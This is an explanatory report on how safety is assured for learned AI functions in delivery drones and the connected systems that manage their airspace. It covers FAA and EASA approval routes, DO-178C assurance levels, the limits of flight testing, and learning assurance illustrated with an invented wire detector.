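# Assurance of AI decision-making in drones and of the connected systems that manage their airspace

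## Drones, shared airspace and what safety assurance means

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Most drones fly within sight of their operator, who can watch for other aircraft and avoid them, and US rules still make this the default. Parcel delivery, pipeline inspection and much police work need flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone. Cameras, receivers and software then detect other aircraft, while a person some miles away watches a screen. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is hard to provide for these flights, partly because engineers train some of the software on data instead of writing its rules, and partly because keeping low-altitude traffic orderly depends on systems that many companies and agencies own.

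The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) grow case by case. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress. Seven drone operators hold air carrier certificates, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026). Since 2020, the FAA has also tested drone flying with state, local and tribal governments in a programme called BEYOND. Participants made more than 70,000 flights in its first phase, over 48,000 of them BVLOS, ExecutiveGov reports.

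Amazon told a Detroit television reporter in November 2026 that it delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone (Javed, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). At one package per flight, Amazon makes as many flights in about eight days as BEYOND has recorded in all its BVLOS operations. The FAA has used BEYOND's data to inform its coming BVLOS rule, so at least part of the evidence for that rule comes from far fewer flights than the rule will govern.

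### One delivery, from order to landing

A customer in a suburb north of Detroit orders a bottle of shampoo, and Amazon delivers it with an MK30, a six-motor drone that it designed and operates. Amazon is therefore both the manufacturer, responsible for the design, and the operator, responsible to the FAA for how the drone is flown. In other services, the manufacturer and operator can be different companies.

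In its papers on Amazon's Tampa service, the FAA describes software that automatically assigns, routes and deconflicts each flight. Strategic deconfliction means adjusting flight plans before take-off so that they do not overlap in space and time. Amazon can do this alone for its own drones, but to avoid conflicts with other companies' drones it needs their flight plans. Drone traffic management exists to share those plans. Under the scheme that GAO outlines, the FAA sets the rules and operators coordinate their flights through outside suppliers, called traffic-management service providers. Airspace Link, a Detroit company, is one such provider, and Javed reports that it helps to coordinate drone traffic across the country, including Amazon's.

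The MK30 takes off from a fenced pad beside a warehouse. It weighs up to 83.2 pounds with its parcel, cruises at up to 73 miles an hour and can serve addresses within 7.5 miles. According to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), a review of the Detroit service, the drone follows a predefined path. It flies out at roughly 180 to 279 feet and returns at 279 to 377 feet, so outbound and returning drones use separate layers of airspace. A pilot monitors the flight. Amazon has said that the pilot of an earlier drone worked from a control room just behind the launch pad. "Remote supervisor" is a better name for the job because, according to the FAA, the MK30 reacts to contingencies without operator input.

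Helicopters, crop dusters, gliders and small planes often fly below 500 feet too. Many of them broadcast their GPS position over a system called ADS-B, which a drone with a receiver can pick up from miles away. Some aircraft do not broadcast, such as gliders with no electrical system to power a transmitter, and police and military flights that the FAA allows to switch theirs off. Detect and avoid, the ability of a drone system to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them without a pilot on board to see them, has to work for both kinds. GAO found that most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B reception, although cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Air traffic control is involved mostly before take-off. GAO notes that a drone operator needs advance authorisation, which comes with a height limit, to fly near airports in controlled airspace.

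The drone descends over the customer's garden, opens its doors and drops the parcel from about 13 feet. If a person comes within about 16 feet of the delivery point, it cancels the drop automatically. After a drop, it climbs straight up, flies home and lands on its pad.

On 20 November 2026, a drone that had delivered shampoo to a back yard in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. According to Mint's account of the FAA's preliminary report, the drone struck the cable and a residential garage and became entangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt. Airspace Link's chief executive told Javed that some low-altitude locations "aren't mapped well enough" and that more detection on the aircraft would probably help, though this is only an informed guess. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, are looking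 into the crash, Aviation Week reports.

### Which functions are learned

A learned function gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by engineers. The makers' own statements fall well short of showing that all the advanced functions on a delivery drone are learned.

Amazon used machine learning to train the MK30's perception system to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, so the drone uses a learned function in both obstacle detection and detect-and-avoid. Amazon has not said how the drone chooses an evasive manoeuvre once it has recognised a helicopter. It also does not mention training when it describes the flight control algorithm, the separate computer that monitors it, or the backup controller that can take over and bring the drone home. Aviation engineers have traditionally written the software for such parts as ordinary code.

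Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* is more precise, though it describes a 2019 design that the company has since replaced. For fixed objects such as chimneys, that design used multi-view stereo vision, which calculates distance geometrically from how an object shifts between images taken from different points. For moving objects such as paragliders, it used computer vision together with machine learning. To check the landing site, it ran stereo vision in parallel with algorithms trained to spot people and animals from above. For wires, Amazon mentioned only "computer-vision techniques we've invented", which could be learned, hand-written or a mixture. So even if the wire detector turns out to have failed at Huntington Woods, it would be premature to call that a failure of machine learning.

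The FAA calls Amazon's route planning automatic, but that doesn't establish that it uses machine learning, since a program that searches a map by fixed rules is also automatic. Using ADS-B messages requires no machine learning, because the receiver decodes a position and ordinary code compares it with the drone's own.

Practice differs between companies. Zipline, another delivery operator, listens for aircraft through eight microphones along the wing. One of its engineers told Popular Science (*These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*) that the system combines conventional signal processing with machine learning to locate the source of the sound. Zipline's fixed-wing drone also carries an emergency parachute, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment* (2026). The parachute works the same way whether or not the faulty software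 used machine learning.

### Hazard, risk and the kinds of official consent

A hazard is a condition that could foreseeably lead to an accident. A thin cable over a garden is a hazard to a climbing drone, and so is a glider with no transmitter. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If one delivery in a million ended in an uncontrolled fall (an invented figure), 6,000 flights a day would lead to about two falls a year. Injuries would be rarer, since a fall injures someone only if they are underneath, so Amazon's planned routes avoid roads and public gathering places.

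Test flights alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. Amazon flew the MK30 on more than 6,300 test flights, totalling 1,070 hours, before it entered service. Even if none of those flights had failed, we could conclude only that the failure rate was below about one in 2,100, at 95% confidence, using the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). With today's traffic, that rate would allow almost three failures a day. The rest of the assurance has to come from analysis of the design, backups that do not share the same weakness, and an argument that connects these to how the drone is used.

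A company builds assurance. The FAA then acts on it through several legal forms, and the Detroit flight involves more than one.

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product, person or organisation meets its requirements. Amazon holds an operating certificate under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, which the FAA issues after finding that a company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". That certificate covers the company. An ordinary cargo plane would also need an airworthiness certificate, but the FAA let Amazon's earlier MK27 drone make deliveries without one, as PaxEx.Aero's *Amazon Prime Air drones secure FAA exemption* explains. The MK30 flies under an exemption from the same section of the law. Amazon also needed relief from rules that assume the pilot can see the surrounding airspace. In the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023),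 the company asked to rely on its detect and avoid system, and the rules at issue included the requirement that pilots see and avoid other aircraft.

Operational approval is permission to do a particular thing in a particular place. Amazon's approval is set out in its operations specifications, a document attached to the certificate. The specifications restrict the Detroit service to four named depots, each with up to 1,000 delivery flights a day. Amazon may not start deliveries from a fifth depot, even with the same drone and software, until the FAA has amended the specifications.

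The FAA has a separate process for approving traffic services, which Autonomy Global's *Approving UTM Services* describes as a risk-based evaluation, not a certification. A provider submits documents that include a safety risk plan and a table tracing each requirement to the feature that meets it. If the FAA is satisfied, operators can count the service as a safety measure when they apply for their own permissions. The FAA gave the first letters of acceptance to Zipline and Wing in July 2024, according to an ICAO working paper (ICAO is the United Nations body for civil aviation). Airspace Link received its letter in September 2025 for a service that reduces the risk of drones hitting each other, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace Link receives FAA approval for UTM service provision*. The letter does not cover helicopters or cables. The European Union is stricter in form and requires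 companies that supply equivalent services to have a certificate.

Acceptance by declaration requires the least work from the regulator. The manufacturer or operator declares that it meets a published standard, keeps the evidence, and the authority accepts the declaration without first making its own full finding. American manufacturers already do this for Remote ID, the radio signal by which most drones broadcast their identity and location. In the EU, an operator can declare that it will fly within one of the published standard scenarios. The proposed US rules for BVLOS flight would let manufacturers make such declarations for whole aircraft. Those rules were still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

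A letter of acceptance is based on an FAA evaluation of the company's service, whereas an accepted declaration initially relies on the company's own statement, which the regulator can check afterwards.

### Failure severity and design assurance levels

In conventional certification, engineers list an aircraft's failure conditions, which are the ways the whole aircraft could go wrong whatever the cause, and grade each by its worst credible effect. The grade sets the design assurance level, from A to E, which determines how rigorously each part must be developed. On an airliner, a catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. A drone has nobody on board, so the harm falls on people below or in other aircraft. JARUS, a group of national authorities that drafts common drone rules, therefore counts a drone failure as catastrophic if it could kill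 even one person. The examples here apply that scale to the delivery flight as illustrations and are not Amazon's own assignments.

| Level | Severity of the failure | Example on a delivery flight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could kill someone | The flight controller fails over an occupied street |
| B | Hazardous: drone lost or safety margins cut sharply, but no death expected | Landing guidance wrecks the drone on a cleared, fenced pad |
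| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | The supervisor's screen loses the drone's position while the drone continues on its route |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of margin | A false battery warning sends the drone home with the parcel |
| E | No safety effect | The customer's arrival notice shows the wrong time |

The levels deal with mistakes in development. Engineers can measure how fast a motor wears out, and for large airliners they must show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Software does not wear out. Its errors are present from the start and show up only when a particular input triggers them, so nobody can give it a believable failure rate in the same way. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, instead requires more careful work at higher levels, with 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level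 D and none at level E. Level A therefore describes how people built and checked the software and does not include a measured probability of failure.

If two independent parts would both have to fail before anyone was in danger, the rules may allow developers to build each to a lower assurance level than a single part would need. A manufacturer might make that argument for an arrangement like Amazon's monitoring computer and backup controller. But a drone that flies under an exemption need not go through the whole process. The phrase "aerospace levels of reliability and redundancy", used by Amazon's chief project engineer, does not correspond to any letter in the table.

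### Three questions

On every flight, the MK30 uses a learned function to recognise people and aircraft. The function's behaviour comes from examples and no engineer wrote down the rule it follows, which raises the question of whether anyone can show that it is safe.

Even if every part could be shown to be safe, it might not be possible to show that the connected whole is safe. The drone, the traffic service, the map and the helicopter's transmitter have different owners, who change them when it suits them. Engineers call this a system of systems.

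When a drone crashes onto a garage, responsibility could lie with the manufacturer, the operator, the supervisor monitoring the flight on a screen, or a company that supplied the map or traffic data.

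## Why learned software does not fit conventional certification

To cancel a drop when somebody is within 16 feet, the MK30 needs one part of its software to decide whether a person is below and another to compare that person's distance with 16 feet. Engineers could write, check and certify the comparison with a method that aircraft makers have used for decades. Several steps of that method do not work for the person detector, because it is a learned function.

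The conventional method is the software standard DO-178C, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe developed jointly. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes following the standard as one acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has matching guidance.

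### From requirement to tested code

Development starts from high-level requirements, which set out what the software must do, such as "cancel the drop if a person is within 16 feet" (an illustration, not Amazon's code). Designers break these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. In this example, they would specify how to calculate the distance, how often to repeat the calculation, and what to do if the camera stops sending pictures. Programmers then write the code. Throughout, the team maintains traceability, meaning links that let a reviewer pick any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or pick a requirement and find its code and tests.

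Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. For the drop, they might try a person at 15 feet, a person at 17 feet, an empty garden and a nonsensical distance. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This record is called structural coverage. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) stress in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that it measures the tests and is not itself a kind of test. Suppose a programmer left in a maintenance mode that skips the check for people. No requirement mentions the mode, so no test switches it on, and the coverage record shows lines that never ran, which somebody then has to explain.

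The coverage rules tighten with the design assurance level. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, the team must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the drone cancels when "a person is near or the battery is low", showing this takes three tests: one with only the person, one with only the low battery, and one with neither. Tests that run every statement can still miss errors. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a programmer types "or" instead of "and", and a single test runs every statement without exposing the mistake.

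Level D has no objectives for structural coverage or low-level requirements. It has 26 objectives in total, compared with 62 at level C, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Most of the difficulty with learned functions comes from the objectives that level C adds.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

DO-178C does not assign software a failure probability, and Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that this is deliberate. Regulators do set numerical limits for the aircraft's failure conditions. For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows about one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, one hazardous condition in 10 million, one major condition in 100,000 and one minor condition in 1,000. When Airbus objected that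 a proposed European rule treated assurance levels as safety objectives, EASA replied that, for development errors, a term like "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process.

Learned software is being compared with a certification method whose success engineers cannot fully explain. As the computer scientist John Rushby describes in *Explaining Certification*, the regulations demand less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, while the software team delivers 71 completed objectives. No calculation leads from the completed objectives to the failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum. His *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) reviews the evidence that the method works and the "possible explanations" for it, and having more than one suggests that the question is not settled.

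### Four claims against learned software

In April 2021 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way engineers develop machine learning. It concluded that the traditional methods are not enough on their own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. The concerns included gaps in training data, unexpected behaviour, decisions that neither designers nor users can interpret, and uncertain outputs feeding into conventional systems designed for definite ones.

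The argument behind the statement comes down to four claims, and they are not equally strong.

The intent of a learned function can be only partly written down, and the rest comes from the training data. Anyone can write "detect a person within 16 feet of the delivery point, in daylight, at least 99 times in 100" and test against it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a process based on such requirements. The process keeps ordinary written requirements above the neural network, treats training as part of system design, and gives the trained network to the software team as a finished design to turn into code. But nobody can write the more detailed requirements that would define what makes a patch of pixels a person. The training examples define that instead. If none of them shows someone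 under a garden umbrella, the network may not detect such a person even though the written requirement covers them, and reviewing the documents will not reveal the gap.

The claim about traceability is stronger. A network's behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map those numbers to particular functions. Conventional software is not perfectly traceable either. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the observation that any non-trivial program contains structure that nobody could have worked out from its top-level specification. But a programmer can write down that extra structure as a "derived requirement", and testers can test it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) checked an airport sign recognition network against the level C objectives and found it practically infeasible to identify derived requirements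 for the network.

How much the missing links matter depends on the level. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links do no harm there, and Dmitriev and colleagues show that a developer can meet every level D objective with a network that stops learning before it enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues partly confirm this in practice, reporting that the FAA agreed a method of compliance with Collins Aerospace for a small level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Some learned software can therefore be certified. But level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects, and pilots can ignore a poor altitude recommendation. A drone that fails to see a helicopter could kill people, so its detection function needs a much higher level unless an independent safeguard provides part of the protection.

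Structural coverage fails for neural networks because the code that runs them mostly repeats the same few operations, multiplying, adding and passing the result on, and every image goes through the same lines. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". A network filled with random numbers would score as well as one that finds people. *Runway Sign Classifier* leaves these coverage measures out of its scope because they reveal so little about a network.

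Conventional software can have this problem too. If a short program takes its behaviour from a large table, running every line does little to show whether the table is right. For such data files, DO-178C requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. This is practical for a small configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network's weights. Statement coverage has a poor reputation even for ordinary code, but there it can identify particular untested lines for somebody to read. It reveals no such gaps in a network.

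The last claim, that nobody can list a learned function's unintended behaviour, is true but does little to distinguish learned software from conventional software. In 2005, software with no neural network accepted data from a failed accelerometer on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, and the aircraft manoeuvred without any command from the pilots. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes the incident to tests that had not considered all possible input conditions. In its guidance for airliners, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for integrated systems or those with complex functions.

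Developers have better ways to look for faults in conventional software than in a neural network, because they can read the code and use coverage analysis to flag the parts that no requirement explains. Once they find a fault, they can locate it in the code, repair it and work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a network to correct one mistake can change weights throughout, and the new version may get something wrong that the old one got right.

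In one special case, a neural network can be checked more completely than most conventional programs are. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that compress a huge table of collision-avoidance advice. The table holds the right answer for every point on a grid of situations, so the researchers could check the networks at every point. The best networks matched at least 97% of the table, and the researchers stored the exceptions in a small table that overrides the network. The combination gives the specified answer at every grid point. Researchers have also proved some properties of similar small networks mathematically. The complete check requires a full table of right answers, however, and no such table exists for photographs of back gardens.

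### How far flight testing can go

If the usual development evidence is missing, an alternative is to fly the drone for many hours and count the failures. The rule applied earlier to Amazon's test flights also works for flight hours. If failures happen at random at an average rate of *p* per flight hour, the chance of flying *T* hours without one is e^(−*pT*). That chance falls to 5% when *pT* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So it takes about 3/*p* hours without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below *p*.

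The table is based on Amazon's current 6,000 flights a day at an assumed 15 minutes each, which gives 1,500 flight hours a day.

| Rate to be shown, per flight hour | Severity with that limit on an airliner | Hours needed with no failure | Time at 1,500 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Minor | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | Major | 300,000 | 200 days |
| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous | 30 million | 20,000 days, about 55 years |
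| 1 in 1 billion | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 2 million days, about 5,500 years |

A drone regulator could set a different limit for each severity level. Even so, the bottom two rows are out of reach, and the 200 days in the second row are worth less than they appear, for several reasons.

The calculation assumes that the hours are independent and that they resemble future hours. Thousands of flights from the same few depots in the same week encounter the same weather and the same cables, so they provide less evidence than the same number of flights spread across the country. A 200-day test that starts in Detroit in April ends in October, before the snow. The calculation also assumes that the software does not change. Strictly, a retrained network is new software and the count starts again at zero, so the test requires 200 days without an update, which is a long time. Finally, the calculation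 assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a drone fails to see a glider passing half a mile away, the flight is still recorded as free of failures.

A single failure during these flights raises the required flight time from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. The flights are also deliveries over people's homes, so the public is exposed to the risk before the evidence is available.

The limits of testing also apply to ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion about such programs at NASA, and found that adding redundant versions did not make the calculation feasible. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise holds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Learned software differs in having less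 evidence beyond testing. The 16-foot comparison has reviewed requirements and readable code. The person detector has much less, and regulators are trying to make up for this with learning assurance, the planned checking of data and training.

### Why accuracy per image is not a failure rate

Developers usually test a detector on a set of images and report the share it gets right, which does not by itself give an accident rate. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so a detector with 99% accuracy would make 360 errors an hour. Drones do not crash nearly that often, so whether an error leads to an accident must depend on other factors.

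Pai (a NASA contractor) applies the step to a system that detects "No Entry" signs while an airliner taxis and warns the crew. The pilots are also looking out, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the parts of the system, assumes two such signs per flight, and calculates that the detector can be allowed to miss a sign on 2 taxi runs in 10,000.

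As the aircraft approaches a sign, the detector examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them show it. It therefore misses the sign only when 7 or more images fail. If each image has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 7 or more failures is

P = Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12−*i*) ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. This is inside the target with room to spare, so Pai sets the limit at 10% misses per image. A detector that sounds dreadful on paper could be good enough, because the system looks 12 times. The same is true of a drone that tracks an approaching helicopter over many frames, where one missed frame may do no harm.

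The result assumes that the images fail independently. If low sun washes out one image, it probably washes out the next eleven. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system misses the sign one time in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate, even though the accuracy per image is still 90%.

Pai accepts that successive frames are correlated, so the formula's assumption does not hold, but argues that the formula only sets the requirement and that developers must verify the real system on real, correlated sequences. That seems right, but it means that meeting the 10% limit on separate images does not show that the system meets its target. By the rule used above, showing this directly would take about 15,000 independent taxi runs without a missed sign.

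Pai also calculates how many images are needed to be confident in the 10% figure. To have at most one chance in 1,000 that the measured error is off by more than 1.2 percentage points, the test set needs about 26,000 independent samples. Twelve frames from one approach do not count as 12 independent samples. The requirements also depend on the formula used. An earlier analysis of the same braking system, which Pai considers poorly justified, required 5 detections out of 12 and allowed a 19% miss rate per image. Pai's calculations leave out false alarms, and including them would tighten the requirements further.

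Converting a detector's errors on images into a failure rate per flight hour also requires exposure, the number of encounters per hour. The hourly rate of missed detections is exposure multiplied by the chance of missing each encounter. In an invented example, a drone that meets a helicopter once in 1,000 flight hours and misses one in 100 will miss a helicopter about once in 100,000 hours. If the same drone makes four deliveries an hour, somebody walks underneath during one delivery in 100, and it again misses one person in 100, it will miss a person about once in 2,500 hours. The detector is equally good at both tasks, but the second rate is 40 times the first because the drone encounters people more often. A developer who quotes accuracy without the number of encounters per hour has not given enough information to calculate the hourly rate.

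### The reply that a fixed model is repeatable

Some engineers think the case against learned software makes it sound stranger than it is. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who describe the difficulties at length, also insist that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". The weights are fixed once training ends, so, as Pai notes, the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. The model still has a failure probability because its inputs vary. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. A learned function can therefore have a numerical requirement and a statistical test, neither of which DO-178C gives to ordinary software.

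Defining the requirement as a success rate over a stated range of conditions resolves most of the concern about intent, but it does nothing for traceability. A test can show that a detector finds 99 people in 100 without showing why, so nobody can use the result to predict what will happen in conditions the test left out. For coverage, this approach measures how well the test data cover the conditions of use instead of how much of the code has run. This measure suits a network better, but it is only as good as the description of those conditions.

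Statistical testing puts an upper limit on how often unintended behaviour occurs, but it does not identify the behaviour. The limit holds while conditions stay like those in the test, and Pai warns that they can drift. Based on the table above, the method is useful for rates around one in 1,000 hours, difficult to apply at one in 100,000 and no help at lower rates.

Repeatability also has a drawback, because a model that misses a certain cable against a certain grey sky will miss it every time, on every drone running that version. Bezzecchi and colleagues overstate the case slightly when they add that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. It responds consistently to identical inputs, but they list sensitivity to small variations as something developers have to test for, and a drone's camera almost never takes the same picture twice.

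So far, regulators and standards writers have set limits close to those this reasoning suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard to address their own statement of concerns, and its first release will cover only levels C and D. It was expected in mid-2026, but in August Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

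## Learning assurance and the operational design domain

Learning assurance is EASA's term for work that produces evidence about a learned function, in place of the code review and tracing that suit ordinary software. The definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, covers "all those planned and systematic actions" that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The function must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing about as well on new inputs as on the training examples, and robustness means continuing to work when something disturbs the input, such as rain on a camera lens.

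The definition contains no numbers. "Adequate" and "sufficient" mean whatever the developer and the regulator agree for a particular function.

Such claims also need to state the operational design domain, the conditions in which a learned function is meant to work and has been shown to work. A developer who specifies daylight but took every photograph at noon has not shown that the function works throughout daylight. EASA also uses the term operational domain for the conditions in which the complete system is meant to work, and the two can differ. For example, a regulator might let a drone fly at dusk although its wire detector works only in full daylight, provided something else keeps the drone away from wires at dusk.

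### A wire detector, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional aircraft development as a V, with requirements running down one side to the code and tests running up the other. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, making a W. To illustrate the steps, suppose a company wants a detector for thin wires at delivery sites. The detector and its figures are invented.

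The detector's requirements are based on the distance the drone needs to stop. The drone climbs away from the drop at 8 feet per second. If it takes one second to notice a wire and begin braking, it travels 8 feet before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 feet per second squared takes another 4 feet (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 12 feet. The engineers add a 3-foot margin and require the detector to find at least 999 wires in 1,000 by the time the drone is 15 feet away.

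If a wire hangs in the drone's way on one delivery in 100, a fleet with this detector will hit a wire about once in 100,000 deliveries. At Amazon's present volume, that is one strike every 17 days.

The company then writes down the operational design domain:

1. Flight phase: descent from 100 feet to 13 feet above the ground, hover, and climb back to 100 feet.
2. Speed: up to 8 feet a second, vertically.
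3. Wires: at least 0.2 inches thick.
4. Light: daylight, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon.
5. Weather: dry or light rain, with no fog or falling snow.
6. Background: grass, paving, roofs, trees or sky.
7. Cameras: clean, working and at full resolution.

The cameras set the limit on thickness. With 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a 0.2-inch wire at 15 feet is about two pixels wide in the image. A cable half as thick would cover about one pixel, which is hard to tell from noise.

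Software on the drone can check most of the conditions that define its operational design domain, because it has a clock and can measure height, speed and light. It cannot check the minimum wire thickness, because it would have to find a wire before measuring it. A thinner wire therefore takes the drone outside the domain without any warning.

Next comes data management. EASA expects the team to define what counts as good data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and to verify the data against that definition. The company's plan looks like this:

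| Set | Sites with a wire | Sites without | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,000 | 15,000 | Adjusting the network's weights |
| Validation | 2,500 | 2,500 | Choosing between candidate networks |
| Test | 5,000 | 5,000 | Measuring the chosen network, once |

Each site is a different garden, and all the pictures of one garden go into the same set. Otherwise the network could score well in the test because it had trained on the same trees and fences. The test set must be large enough to show the required miss rate of below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This takes about 3,000 wires with no misses, or about 4,750 with one, so 5,000 sites allow for one miss. Sites without wires are included because a detector that raised the alarm everywhere would never miss a wire but would prevent every delivery.

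Five backgrounds, four kinds of light and weather, three wire thicknesses and two flight directions make 120 combinations, which leaves about 42 test sites for each. Even if the system detects the wire at all 42, that shows only that its miss rate for that combination is below about 7%. The company could truthfully claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 overall and still know very little about how well the system detects thin cables against a grey sky during a climb. Collecting many more sites for the combinations that most worry the engineers would address this, but it is expensive.

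Labels are a subtler problem because a person marking wires on photographs will tend to overlook the same faint ones that the network misses, and the test will then count those misses as correct. The labels therefore have to come from a survey of the wires on site.

The team trains many candidate networks and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. EASA wants the developer to document every step from raw data to final weights, so that an engineer who later finds a fault can trace it to its source. A developer who wants credit for the training process itself must also qualify the training tools, which means showing that they can be trusted. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on those tools and to concentrate on the finished, frozen model. Once the team has used the test set, it cannot retrain and test again on the same gardens, because that would gradually fit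 the network to the test.

The generalisation check estimates how much worse the network could do in new gardens, and EASA calls for bounds that the developer can quantify. One general formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured error rate, where *n* is the number of independent test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 5,000 wires and δ at 5%, the addition is 1.7 percentage points, so even a test with no misses would support only a claim that the network misses at most about one wire in 60. The calculation behind the dataset plan gives a much tighter bound because it uses the fact that the test found almost no misses. Bounds based on the size of a network and its training set are usually looser still, so for the wire detector the theory adds little to a large, fair test.

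To check robustness, the team reruns the model on the test images with added blur, glare, noise and raindrops and counts the detections that disappear. A wire only two pixels wide can be lost with slight degradation.

During implementation, engineers move the network from the large computers that trained it to the small one on the drone. They usually compress it by storing the weights less precisely or shrinking the images. If they cut the image from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, the two-pixel wire becomes half a pixel wide and may vanish. EASA therefore requires the developer to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model. Programmers then write the code under DO-178C as usual.

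The last step is verification on the target hardware. The team runs the test images through the drone's own computer, compares each answer with that of the original network and measures the delay, because a wire detected half a second too late counts as missed. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checking the code alone cannot establish whether the network still matches the trained one, so the match has to be tested once the parts are together. Flights at real sites then show whether the drone stops short of the wires. If the company later switches to a different processor, it must analyse which of these results still hold.

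### EASA's levels and its unfinished rules

EASA classifies AI applications by how they share work with people, separately from how severe a failure would be. At level 1, the AI assists a person. At level 2, the two work as a team, and the AI may act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0 for automation that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.

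The wire detector probably belongs at level 3. A pilot supervises the flight on a screen miles away, but the drone covers the last 15 feet to the wire in under two seconds, which is too little time for the pilot to do anything useful.

EASA's guidance is least settled for level 3. The current edition of its concept paper, Issue 02 from March 2024, covers only levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. The proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds two techniques (EASA, 2026). One is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A developer might use it to train a drone to choose evasive manoeuvres. The other is symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA was still calling the document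 a proposal on 5 December.

Binding rules are being developed separately. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements reach aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules on AI safety components must take them into account. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant for the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and, in time, for others.

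The specifications are generic. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to write them into the rules for each domain. EASA's list of recent work, prepared for a September 2026 conference, includes the first proposal and the draft concept paper but no second proposal. A European drone maker can therefore see what EASA is likely to ask for, but not yet how those requirements will apply to drones.

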